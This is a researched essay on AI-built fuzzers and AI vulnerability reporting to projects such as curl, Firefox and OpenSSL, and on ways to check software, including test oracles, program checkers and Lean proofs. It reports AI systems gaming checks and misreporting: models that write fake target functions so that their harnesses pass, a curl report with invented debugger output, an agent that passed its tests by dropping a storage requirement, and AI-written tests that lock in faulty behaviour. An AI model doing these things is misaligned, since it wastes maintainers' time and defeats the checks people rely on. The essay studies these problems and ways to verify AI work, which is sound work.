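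AI models produce another version of this failure when they can't work out how to use a library. Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote a fake version of the function they were supposed to test. The harness compiles and calls a function with the right name, but the fuzzer tests the fake. When DeepSeek V3.2 was given only the function's declaration, 24 of the 61 harnesses that passed the usual checks contained a fake. With header files and examples of real use, 23 of 70 did. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra information reduced the number from 6 of 56 to none of 64.

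Yang and colleagues added a check that rejects any harness that defines a function with the same name as its target. The check is simple and doesn't depend on an AI's judgement, but it won't catch a fake helper with a different name, such as `create_buffer_mock`, which a model invented in one of their examples to prepare the data for the real target. Even with the check, 12.5% of HarnessAgent's harnesses never reached the target function in an hour of fuzzing, compared with 18.4% for the best earlier system they tested.

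### QuartetFuzz's four principles

Sheng and colleagues argue that developers should check whether a harness is correct before they start fuzzing, instead of working it out later from the crashes. They propose four principles:

1. **The harness has no bugs of its own.** Suppose someone replays the library calls for each input separately, in a fresh process, and none of them causes a fault. The harness must then also handle the same inputs one after another without crashing. A harness that leaves old data behind between inputs can fail this test.
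2. **The harness follows the library's rules.** It must prepare objects before using them, call functions in a permitted order with valid arguments, check the results and release what it has finished with.
3. **The harness respects the library's public boundary.** If it makes the library crash, another harness that uses only public functions must be able to cause the same crash. Otherwise, an outsider probably couldn't cause it either.
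4. **The harness tests something that matters.** The function it calls must lead to the code of interest, and that code must do something risky, such as copying memory.

The libyaml harness broke the first principle, and the toy encoder harness breaks the second. Sheng and colleagues also write the principles as formulas, but admit that no program can evaluate them for real code, so they approximate the first two with 16 smaller checks. For the other two, they use a map of which functions call which, and a language model fills the gaps.

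The fourth principle depends on choosing a sensible function to test. To see how well an AI does this, the researchers described the purpose of 100 human-written harnesses to Claude Opus 4.6, which picked the same function as the human author in 91 cases. They left the function's name out of 40 descriptions, and the model still picked the same function in 35 of those. As in the coverage comparison, the model may have seen some of the harnesses in training.

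QuartetFuzz tests the first two principles by having the AI attack its own harness. The AI reads the harness, decides which of the 16 checks the harness is most likely to fail, and writes an input to trigger each failure. For example, if the harness should reject inputs that are too short, the AI writes a very short one. To check for data left over from an earlier input, it sends two different inputs in a row. The debugger and the sanitizers then show whether the attack succeeded. The AI made 362 of these attacks on the 96 working harnesses from the earlier comparison with human work, an average of nearly four each.

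Twelve of the 16 checks can be tested like this. QuartetFuzz handles the other four, such as whether the harness contains a local copy of the library's code, by reading and analysing the source. A crash also doesn't show whether the harness or the library is at fault. With the toy encoder, an input with an odd third byte would cause the crash immediately, but a language model would still have to decide which to blame. PromeFuzz got this judgement wrong on libaom. The same AI system writes the harness, chooses the attacks and judges the results, so its approval isn't an independent check for someone who distrusts it.

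### The 42 bug reports

Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to write 115 harnesses for 23 projects and ran each harness for ten hours. The tests produced 81 crashes, and QuartetFuzz attributed 44 of them to the harness. It fixed those harnesses and treated the other 37 crashes as library bugs. Later runs with specially generated starting inputs added five more, and the researchers sent maintainers 42 reports in total.

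Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 of the 42 reported bugs, rejected two reports, and had not yet answered the other 11. Sheng and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, which is 2 out of 42. Among the 31 answered reports, the rate is 6.5%. All 11 unanswered reports went to projects that had not agreed beforehand to work with the researchers.

This is close to FuzzAgent's result at the same stage, where the researchers withdrew 6 (5.6%) of the 108 bugs that had passed their own review. Both systems produced many more false alarms before filtering. The low final rates show that careful filtering works, but AI-written harnesses still cause many crashes that don't come from bugs in the library.

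FuzzingBrain also used QuartetFuzz's methods on Chromium and the libraries it depends on, and some of the resulting reports are probably among the 42. In two weeks, the team generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries. It discarded 52 crashes as flaky, duplicated or caused by the harness, and filed 30 reports. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 16, rejected three and had not answered 11. The false-alarm rate was therefore 10% for all the reports, or 16% for those with an answer. The team's April 2026 update gives a rate of under 5% for all 103 reports it had filed, but maintainers had confirmed only 70 of them, and 33 were still in progress.

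Sheng and colleagues also asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-written harnesses and bug reports, and 58% of the projects never replied. The researchers describe 24% as receptive and 10% as refusing outright, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all 50 projects or only of those that replied. The maintainers' main concern was trust, because earlier automated tools had sent them many convincing reports that took time to investigate and turned out to be false alarms. There were too few replies to show how common this view is.

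### An audit of 586 harnesses written by people

Sheng and colleagues also had their system check 586 existing harnesses from 70 C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz, which cost about $720. Experienced developers had written and reviewed these harnesses, and Google had been running many of them for years. The system checked them against only the first two principles, because a library's own developers may have good reasons to test internal functions.

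For each suspected mistake, the AI rewrote the harness and ran the old and new versions for 60 seconds each. The researchers sent the new version to the maintainers only if it reached at least as much code as the old one. If the AI couldn't produce such a version in five attempts, it assumed its suspicion was wrong and dropped the case.

The audit found 53 violations in 28 projects, about one for every 11 harnesses. Maintainers confirmed 45 of them and had fixed 35 by the time of the paper. The researchers withdrew one further report after a maintainer explained that the library already handled the problem. Fourteen of the violations had caused false alarms. Others had kept harnesses from testing much. In HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text, a harness was reading the memory address of the fuzzer's input instead of the input itself. Fixing this took a one-character change and increased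 the harness's coverage 29-fold.

The high confirmation rate is good evidence that these were real mistakes, but weaker evidence for the four principles, because Sheng and colleagues developed them while examining the same 586 harnesses. The audit also can't show how many mistakes it missed, and FuzzingBrain warns that a project with no violations may still have faulty harnesses. Nobody has audited a comparable set of AI-written harnesses in the same way, so these results don't show whether people or AI make more mistakes.

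In two cases, repairing a harness exposed a bug in the library. An OpenSSL harness called functions in the wrong order, so the fuzzer never reached the code for DES, an old encryption method. Once the AI corrected the order, the fuzzer found within seconds that the code could read past the end of a block of memory. The bug was more than 25 years old, and OpenSSL's developers have since fixed it. In tidy-html5, which cleans up web pages, adding a missing call to the harness exposed a memory leak.

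The OpenSSL fault may not have been very dangerous. Sheng and colleagues estimated its severity as high, but FuzzingBrain's update lists it as low. It still shows how little a clean run can prove, because this harness could have run for another 25 years without testing DES.

### Testing a tool without trusting its author

A developer, such as the one with the image parser, could plant a known fault in the software and check whether the fuzzer finds it. This tests the harness, the build settings, the engine and the sanitizer together. In libyaml, a fault planted in the code that writes files would have exposed the broken harness, because the fuzzer would never have found the fault. An auditor should choose the faults after the AI has finished, so that the AI can't write the harness to suit them.

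One planted fault is not much of a test, though. Suppose the fuzzer would find a share *q* of all faults of a certain kind. The chance that it finds all of *m* planted ones is then *q*^*m*. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

*q* = 0.05^(1/*m*)

If a fuzzer finds all ten planted faults, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 74%, so it could still miss about a quarter of similar faults. Raising that bound to 95% would take 59 successes in a row. Both figures assume that the planted faults resemble the unknown ones. Reused old bugs may be easier to find than unknown ones, because somebody has already found them. Planted faults also don't test for false alarms, so the toy encoder harness could get a perfect score.

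Coverage takes less work to check and is good at revealing code that a harness never reaches. It would have shown that the libyaml harness wasn't testing the writing code, if somebody had looked at that part of the report and not just the total. It would also expose a fake function, because the real one would show no coverage. But coverage doesn't show whether the harness used the library correctly. The toy encoder harness could run every line of the encoder and still report a fault that isn't there.

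The auditor could also ask a person or a different AI to write a second harness without seeing the first. If only one crashes, the difference between them may explain why. A correct harness for the toy encoder would avoid the false alarm by setting aside three bytes per pixel for colour pictures. A second harness may also reach different code, even if the same AI system writes it. In tests of FuzzAgent, coverage typically varied by about 10% between attempts at writing the harnesses, but by 1.3% between runs of the same harnesses.

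This method fails if both authors make the same mistake. FuzzingBrain reports that every harness that used the relevant part of OpenSSL called the functions in the same wrong order. AI systems may be especially prone to this, because they learn from existing harnesses and may read them again before writing new ones. They can also copy a program's existing mistakes into their tests. Two careful authors could easily break the same rule if it isn't written down, as with some of the behaviour that maintainers told Lyu's team was normal.

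Trying to break the harness can find mistakes that ordinary fuzzing takes a long time to reach. An auditor can use the same kinds of attack as QuartetFuzz, but should choose them independently of the AI that wrote the harness. Auditors can only attack weaknesses they have thought of. A harness could also survive every attack without testing enough of the library, for example if it calls a function correctly but always with the same settings.

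The best test of a reported crash may be to try to reproduce it without the harness. Before filing a report, FuzzingBrain tries to reproduce the crash with the library's own command-line program, or with a program of about 30 lines that uses only public functions. If the toy library came with a command-line encoder, the auditor could give it an ordinary colour picture of the same size and see that nothing went wrong. Lyu and colleagues found that at least seven of their 21 libaom bugs could be triggered through libaom's command-line tools. A bug that can't be triggered this way may still be real, because such tools don't use every feature of a library. The short program can help in those cases, but someone has to check that it follows the rules too.

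Reproducing a crash outside the harness can't show what the fuzzer missed, and it doesn't guarantee that maintainers will accept the report. FuzzingBrain reported a memory fault in V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, that had passed all of FuzzingBrain's checks. V8's developers rejected the report because an attacker would need to control a type of file that their security policy treats as trusted. The FuzzingBrain team now keeps a list of such policies for each library, and every entry must cite a document or statement from the library's maintainers.

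All these tests are better at finding honest mistakes than flaws that an AI has deliberately hidden.

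## AI-built fuzzers compared with AI that reports bugs directly

An AI that can write a fuzzer can also read the code itself and report what seems wrong. In 2026 AI systems became very good at this. Some of their reports only claim that a function is faulty, while others include a reproducer. If a report with a reproducer is as reliable as a crash found by a fuzzer, the developer with the image parser may not need a fuzzer.

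### Security reports to curl

The curl project, which makes a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, began paying rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities in 2019. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, it paid over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did from 2025. Stenberg blamed a flood of AI-written reports that nobody had checked, and people who exaggerated minor faults. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

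Some of the bad reports seemed to contain evidence. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 that came with a proof of concept and debugger output. The report described a bug in a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on it. A reproducer protects maintainers from such reports only if they run it, because an AI can invent a convincing transcript as easily as a convincing claim.

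By April 2026 the reports had improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15–16% of them again described real vulnerabilities, although nearly all now involved AI and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The higher volume still meant more work. For every 100 reports in 2025, at least 95 of which were not vulnerabilities, there were now about 200, of which about 170 were not. More of those 170 described ordinary bugs worth fixing, however.

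Reproducers may have contributed to the recovery, since AI-written reports now often include good ones. But the models had also improved, and curl had stopped paying for reports. The figures don't show how much each change contributed.

In May 2026, someone used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released to only a few organisations, to look for bugs in curl's 178,000 lines of code without running the program. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg says that curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

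The model had confirmed its findings by rereading the source code, so "confirmed" meant only that the same AI had given a second verdict. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with almost no false alarms. Reading the code therefore worked well for finding mistakes but poorly for deciding which ones were vulnerabilities.

### Running the program before reporting

Anthropic's usual procedure in 2026 added a step in which the model runs the software. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access. The model first ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy reads the code and runs the program to test any suspected faults, using a debugger if necessary. It then either reports that it found nothing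 or submits a bug report with a reproducer. Another copy judges whether the bug is real and important enough to pass on.

Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory faults, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. To confirm a suspected write outside a block of memory, the model has to produce an input that makes the sanitizer stop the program. If no such write is possible, the model normally can't produce that input, so the mistake uses some computing time but doesn't reach a maintainer.

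*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code and sending Mozilla 112 bug reports. After seeing a few, Mozilla asked Anthropic to send the rest in bulk, without having a person validate each one first. All 112 were real bugs, and 22 of them were vulnerabilities.

Tools like AddressSanitizer can raise false alarms, as happened with the toy encoder, so Carlini and colleagues' conclusion that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations" is too strong as a general rule. Firefox largely avoids such false alarms because its test cases are mostly web pages and scripts, which a browser has to handle safely whoever wrote them.

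Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company's engineers had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code, but there were too many false alarms to do this on a large scale. They later built a system on top of their fuzzing infrastructure that lets a model write and run test cases and dismiss suspected bugs it can't reproduce. Mozilla credits the improvement to both this system and more capable models.

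In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of these for a single release, while only about 37 came from Mozilla's own use of fuzzing and other older methods. This is not a fair comparison, because fuzzers had been testing Firefox for years and had presumably found the easier bugs already. But it does show that direct search by AI finds many bugs that long-running fuzzers miss, as it did with the 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg.

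### What Anthropic counts as valid

Anthropic has applied its procedure to hundreds of open-source projects and publishes running totals. These are the figures that Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
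| Total sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

A finding is "valid" if the firm reproduced it and judged it a real vulnerability. The 94.2% includes faults that somebody had already reported and faults that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because normal use never reaches the code. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

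The figure doesn't apply to everything in the table. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a candidate can be a crash or just a hypothesis, and people have reviewed only 17% of them. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the unreviewed ones may be quite different. The firms also didn't check 63% of the findings that maintainers received. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, which Anthropic warns may include false alarms.

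Mythos Preview is less reliable at judging how serious a bug is than at finding valid bugs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical severity. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them valid, but agreed that the severity was high or critical in only 62.4% of cases.

Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it reports vulnerabilities. Patching is even slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities and 97 known patches as of 22 May. By November, Anthropic had disclosed about 3,500 more vulnerabilities and knew of 532 more patches. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

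For each report, curl's maintainers verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and write an advisory. A reproducer mostly helps them verify the claim. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Its October release then had to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

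AI could take over more of the reviewing. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested this on warnings from static analysers, which examine code without running it. On a set of recent C and C++ warnings, an AI agent that could explore the codebase recognised 95.5% of the false alarms, while the same model answering from a single prompt recognised 36.4%. So an AI's verdicts can become much better when it investigates further, even if it produces no reproducer. But about one in 22 of the warnings the agent dismissed was a real vulnerability, and nobody would normally look at dismissed warnings again.

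### Google's case for fuzzing

In July 2026 Kilian and Ingram gave two reasons to keep fuzzing now that AI can search for bugs directly. Fuzzing has a "near-zero false positive rate", while AI scanners often raise false alarms. Even if the scanners stopped raising false alarms, most projects could not afford to scan a large codebase continuously with the best models.

The first argument is weaker for AI-written fuzzers because, before filtering, their harnesses often turn up more false alarms than real bugs. The next table compares reports that maintainers received and answered.

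| Reports | Support for each claim | Answered | Real faults | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's main findings in curl | A second look at the code | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner on curl | Reproducer | 45 | 41 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox | Crashing input | 112 | 112 | 22 |
| QuartetFuzz on 23 projects | Crash from an AI-written fuzzer | 31 | 29 | – |

QuartetFuzz's reports were right 94% of the time, about the same as Anthropic's rate for reviewed findings, although security firms rather than maintainers judged Anthropic's findings. When both methods include a reproducer and careful filtering, fuzzing has no obvious advantage in avoiding false alarms. The first row covers only five findings, so it is weak evidence about reports without reproducers.

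In the second row, 91% of the reports described real faults but only 11% described vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg explains that most of the faults were too unlikely to affect anyone, and that curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. One report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Reproducers and fuzzer crashes both show that something happens, but people still have to decide whether it matters.

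Google's argument about cost has better support. Sheng and colleagues spent about $300 on language models to write and test QuartetFuzz's 115 harnesses, and another $500 to generate better starting inputs for some of them. That is about $28 for each of the 29 bugs that maintainers confirmed, excluding the cost of the machines. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over the OpenBSD operating system. The runs produced several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars each. OpenBSD is a hard target known for its security, so part of the difference may come from the software rather than the method.

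The difference in cost grows when the software changes. Running the fuzzer on the next release takes computing time and some upkeep, while another full AI scan would cost $20,000 at the same prices. Projects can reduce the cost of rescanning by scanning only the changes, as Mozilla plans to do. Maintainers may not have to pay for either method. Google pays for OSS-Fuzz, and Anthropic pays for OSS Scanner, which copies the idea and scans important open-source projects.

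### Systems that did both in DARPA's contest

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects. The scored projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

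The organisers awarded points according to how much of a developer's time an answer would save. A correct verdict on another tool's warning earned up to 1 point, an input that made the program fail earned up to 2, and a working patch earned up to 6. The penalty for false reports seems lenient given curl's experience, since a system that was right only half the time on a project lost just 6% of its points there.

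The five teams that combined fuzzing with an AI that wrote inputs to trigger suspected faults took the first five places. The two teams that relied on fuzzing to trigger faults came last. This is only suggestive, because patches earned the most points and the teams differed in many other ways.

The methods could still help each other. Suppose an AI suspects a fault deep in the image parser and writes a file to trigger it. Even if the parser doesn't crash, the file may get past checks that randomly changed files would rarely pass, so the fuzzer can use it as a starting input. The AI can also learn from the fuzzer's saved files how to reach a particular piece of code. All five teams passed inputs from the AI to the fuzzer, and three also passed inputs from the fuzzer to the AI.

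All six teams that used AI to produce starting inputs had it write Python scripts that generate them. This is a small version of Barstad's advice to ask for a program instead of an answer, but the teams probably did it because models struggle to write binary files directly.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a later system that combines the two methods, and compares it with an AI agent working alone. On 40 vulnerabilities from the contest, the combined system found 36, while the coding agent Claude Code found 26. The combined system's AI listed 1,030 suspicious places in the code, and the system discarded any that it couldn't turn into a crash. The AI wrongly dismissed one real vulnerability, but the fuzzer still found it, helped by inputs the AI had written while pursuing false leads. The test cost $1,786, or about $50 per vulnerability found.

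None of this tests whether an AI can build a good fuzzer from scratch, because the AI directed fuzzers that already worked. The contest's scored projects already had harnesses, and the organisers excluded five projects from scoring because they had none.

### What a reusable tool adds to a reproducer

Most of the reduction in false alarms seems to come from evidence that a machine can check, whether or not the AI wrote a reusable tool to find it. For the Firefox reports, the AI supplied only the inputs, and people had built the tool that confirmed the faults. This is closer to Regehr's approach than to Barstad's. An auditor can also check a short reproducer in less time than a harness.

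A good fuzzer remains useful after the first bugs are fixed. OpenSSL's developers adopted one of QuartetFuzz's rewritten harnesses, which covered 2.64 times as many branches as the old one, and can run it on future versions. The developers of the image library libwebp improved their own fuzzer using QuartetFuzz's as a guide. Reproducers can also be reused, but more narrowly. The developers of the PDF library PDFBox added QuartetFuzz's crashing inputs to their regular tests, which will now catch the same bugs if they return.

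The bigger difference appears when the AI finds nothing. Mythos Preview reported finding no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl and listed the parts of the code it had covered. Stenberg's team could not measure how thoroughly it had examined each part, so the report was still just a verdict. With a fuzzer, they could have measured its code coverage or planted a fault to see whether it found it. These checks have serious limits, but they don't depend on the AI's account of its own work.

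However, when a fuzzer reports nothing, that is evidence only about the faults it can detect. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of them. AddressSanitizer would probably have missed most of the other 67, because recognising them requires knowing what curl was supposed to do.

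## Deciding what counts as an error: tests, specifications and proofs

A crash is an error in almost any program, but a tax program that prints the wrong total finishes normally, and only someone who knows the tax rules can see the mistake. Software testers call the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct the *oracle problem*, where the oracle is whatever makes that decision. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) separates triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the program's output differs from the correct output, and detects it only if the oracle flags the output as wrong. A fuzzer with a poor oracle can therefore trigger the same fault many times without reporting it.

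### How much a person has to supply

Suppose people owe 20% of their income above 10,000, and a tax program leaves out the 10,000 allowance. Someone who earns 30,000 owes 4,000, but the program prints 6,000. The table lists five kinds of oracle, roughly in order of how much a person has to supply.

| Oracle | What a person supplies | Does it catch the missing allowance? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | Almost nothing | No, because the program uses memory correctly |
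| Comparison | A second program that does the same job | Yes, unless it has the same mistake |
| General property | A rule for all inputs, such as "earning more never lowers the tax" | No, because the wrong totals obey this rule too |
| Example tests | The right answer for each chosen input | Yes for an income of 30,000, no for an income of 0 |
| Full specification | The whole tax rule, stated precisely | Yes |

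A well-chosen general property can help define what counts as an error without anyone having to work out the correct output for each input. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. But a program that left the data unchanged would also have this property, so somebody has to add a requirement about size.

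Example tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Lorica mentions a coding agent that passed every test after making a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store the data.

An AI can write any of these oracles, but for the last three it has to decide what the right behaviour is. A person who accepts its expected answers without reading them is still relying on the AI's verdicts.

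### Tests that preserve the bug

An AI that writes tests for existing code usually has to guess the code's purpose by reading it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this goes wrong. They took 145 real changes to three Python libraries and planted small faults in them, such as a reversed comparison. They kept only the faults that the library's own tests missed and that an AI could expose when shown the correct and faulty code together. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code, but saw only the faulty version. It had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed.

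| Result of the AI's test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the faulty code, failed on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Failed on the faulty code, passed on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests in the first row require the faulty behaviour, so they fail when somebody repairs the fault. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, which made an ordinary call raise an error, and the AI wrote a test that required the error. The researchers carried each fault and its test forward through the project's later changes, and at the end 83% to 91% of the tests still required the faulty behaviour.

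An AI had exposed all of these faults when it could see the correct code, so the tests missed them mainly for lack of information about what the code should do. The procedure made this worse by pushing the model towards tests that pass. Charoosaei and colleagues copied it from existing tools, which normally discard a test that keeps failing and so would have discarded every test in the second row, the only ones that found the fault.

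Haiku 4.5 is a small model and the faults were artificial, so the percentages may differ for stronger models and real bugs. But other work suggests the same thing. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an experiment on small benchmark functions in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

One remedy is to withhold the code from the AI that writes the tests. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had models write test oracles from written requirements alone. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program, which is what a tester wants when the program may be wrong. The study was a small pilot, and the method needs correct written requirements.

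### The compiler that passed its tests

Claude's C Compiler shows that a program can pass a large set of example tests and still have many bugs. According to Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a team at Anthropic spent over $20,000 on API calls to have Claude Opus 4.6 write it, and it can compile the Linux kernel. It also passed the "torture tests" of GCC, a leading C compiler, but Regehr counts 34 bugs that remained. Each bug made it *miscompile* some programs, meaning it silently turned correct source code into a program that did the wrong thing.

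Miscompilations are a good example of the oracle problem. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) gives a tiny C program that tests whether 1 is greater than 255. With some compilers, the result was yes. A person can see that this is wrong, but nobody can work out the right answer by hand for thousands of randomly generated programs.

Regehr's research group built two program generators that avoid this problem in different ways, as Regehr (2026) explains in an earlier post about the compiler. YARPGen can predict what each program it generates should print. Csmith doesn't have that ability, so its users compile each program with two compilers, or with optimisation on and off, and compare the results. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing with Csmith, during which the team reported more than 325 previously unknown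 bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

Comparing compilers can flag an error where there is none, because the C standard leaves the behaviour of some programs undefined, and two correct compilers may disagree about them. Regehr once gave Codex a failing program whose behaviour had become undefined while he was shortening it. Codex went badly wrong trying to "fix" the compiler, and he discarded its work.

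In the first tests, Claude's C Compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr shortened one failing program until it did little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3 and print the result. He had Codex repair each bug using only the shortened programs and, for comparison, two good compilers. After 11 repairs, the compiler handled about 200,000 programs from each generator overnight without a miscompilation. Regehr doesn't explain why he reports 11 bugs in this post and 34 in his later one.

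The 3/*n* rule suits these overnight runs better than a coverage-guided fuzzer, because the generators produce each program from scratch. The rule gives a failure rate below about one in 67,000, but only for the kinds of program the generators produce. Regehr is sure that the compiler has more bugs in parts of C that neither generator uses.

Csmith's method depends on other C compilers that people already trust. Most software has no trusted second implementation to compare against. An AI could write another version, but it might repeat the first version's mistakes, as a second harness might.

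### Checking an answer without repeating the work

For some mathematical problems, a short program can check an answer with much less work than it takes to find one, and without a second implementation. The best-known example is a test for matrix products that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s.

Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*. The last entry should be 50, but the AI has put 51:

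```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    claimed C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |                | 43  51 |
```

Freivalds' test picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is right, the two are always equal. With *r* = (0, 1), the error shows:

*Br* = (6, 8), so *A*(*Br*) = (1×6 + 2×8, 3×6 + 4×8) = (22, 50)

*Cr* = (22, 51)

The test misses the error when *r* = (1, 0). *Br* is then (5, 7), and *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), because this vector picks out only the first column of *C*, which is correct. Two of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

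The test catches any wrong product at least half the time. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*, and suppose *C* is wrong in row *i* and column *j*, so that *D*ᵢⱼ is not zero. Entry *i* of *Dr* is

*D*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ + (terms that depend on the other entries of *r*)

Whatever the other entries are, *r*ⱼ = 0 and *r*ⱼ = 1 give different totals, so at most one total can be zero. The test misses the error only if all of *Dr* is zero, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/2. After 20 rounds with independent vectors, it is at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

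For two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, the ordinary method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test takes three million, so 20 rounds take about 6% of the work. The whole checker is short enough to read:

```python
import secrets

def times(M, v):                          # a matrix times a vector
    return [sum(m * x for m, x in zip(row, v, strict=True)) for row in M]

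def product_is_right(A, B, C, rounds=20):
    for _ in range(rounds):
        r = [secrets.randbelow(2) for _ in C[0]]      # random 0s and 1s
        if times(A, times(B, r)) != times(C, r):
            return False
    return True
```

Somebody still has to read the program carefully. Without `strict=True`, Python pairs up two lists and ignores any extra numbers in the longer one, so the program would accept a claimed product with its last column missing. The program also works only for whole numbers, because rounding errors would make it reject correct products of decimals.

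This guarantee is much stronger than anything a fuzzer offers. Five million random inputs would almost certainly miss the parser fault that depends on one 32-bit value, but Freivalds' bound holds for every wrong product, even one designed to deceive, as long as the AI can't predict the random vectors when it gives its answer.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned the idea into a general definition in the late 1980s. Suppose a program *P* is supposed to compute a function *f*. A *program checker* for *f* takes *P*, an input *x* and a number *k* that sets how sure the user wants to be. It must meet two conditions:

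- If *P* is correct on every input, the checker accepts *P*(*x*) with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.
- If *P*(*x*) is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.

The checker may also run *P* on other inputs. If *P* is right about *x* but wrong elsewhere, the checker may either accept or reject. Blum and Kannan also required a checker to do much less work of its own than the fastest known way of computing *f*. This stops it from solving the problem again, perhaps with the same mistake. Freivalds' test with *k* rounds meets all these requirements.

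Program checkers rely on a mathematical relationship between question and answer. Tax rules and image formats rarely have a convenient one, so the developer with the parser can't expect an AI to supply such a checker.

### How Lean checks a proof that nobody has read

A proof can cover every possible input, and a computer can check it however long it is. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type, like "number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is a value of that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When a proof applies this function to a value, Lean checks that the value is a proof of P before accepting the result as a proof of Q. It checks every step this way, down to the definitions and a few axioms.

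A small part of Lean called the *kernel* does this checking. People, search programs and AI models can produce the steps by any method, because the kernel rejects wrong ones. The trusted base therefore includes the kernel and the axioms, but not the author of the proof.

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of the famous Collatz conjecture about whole numbers passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that this took a separate bug in each. Lawrence Paulson, a critic of Lean's design, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no independent checker that had ever caught an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. But within days, Selsam and Lean's developers used an AI to find more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda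 caught all of them.

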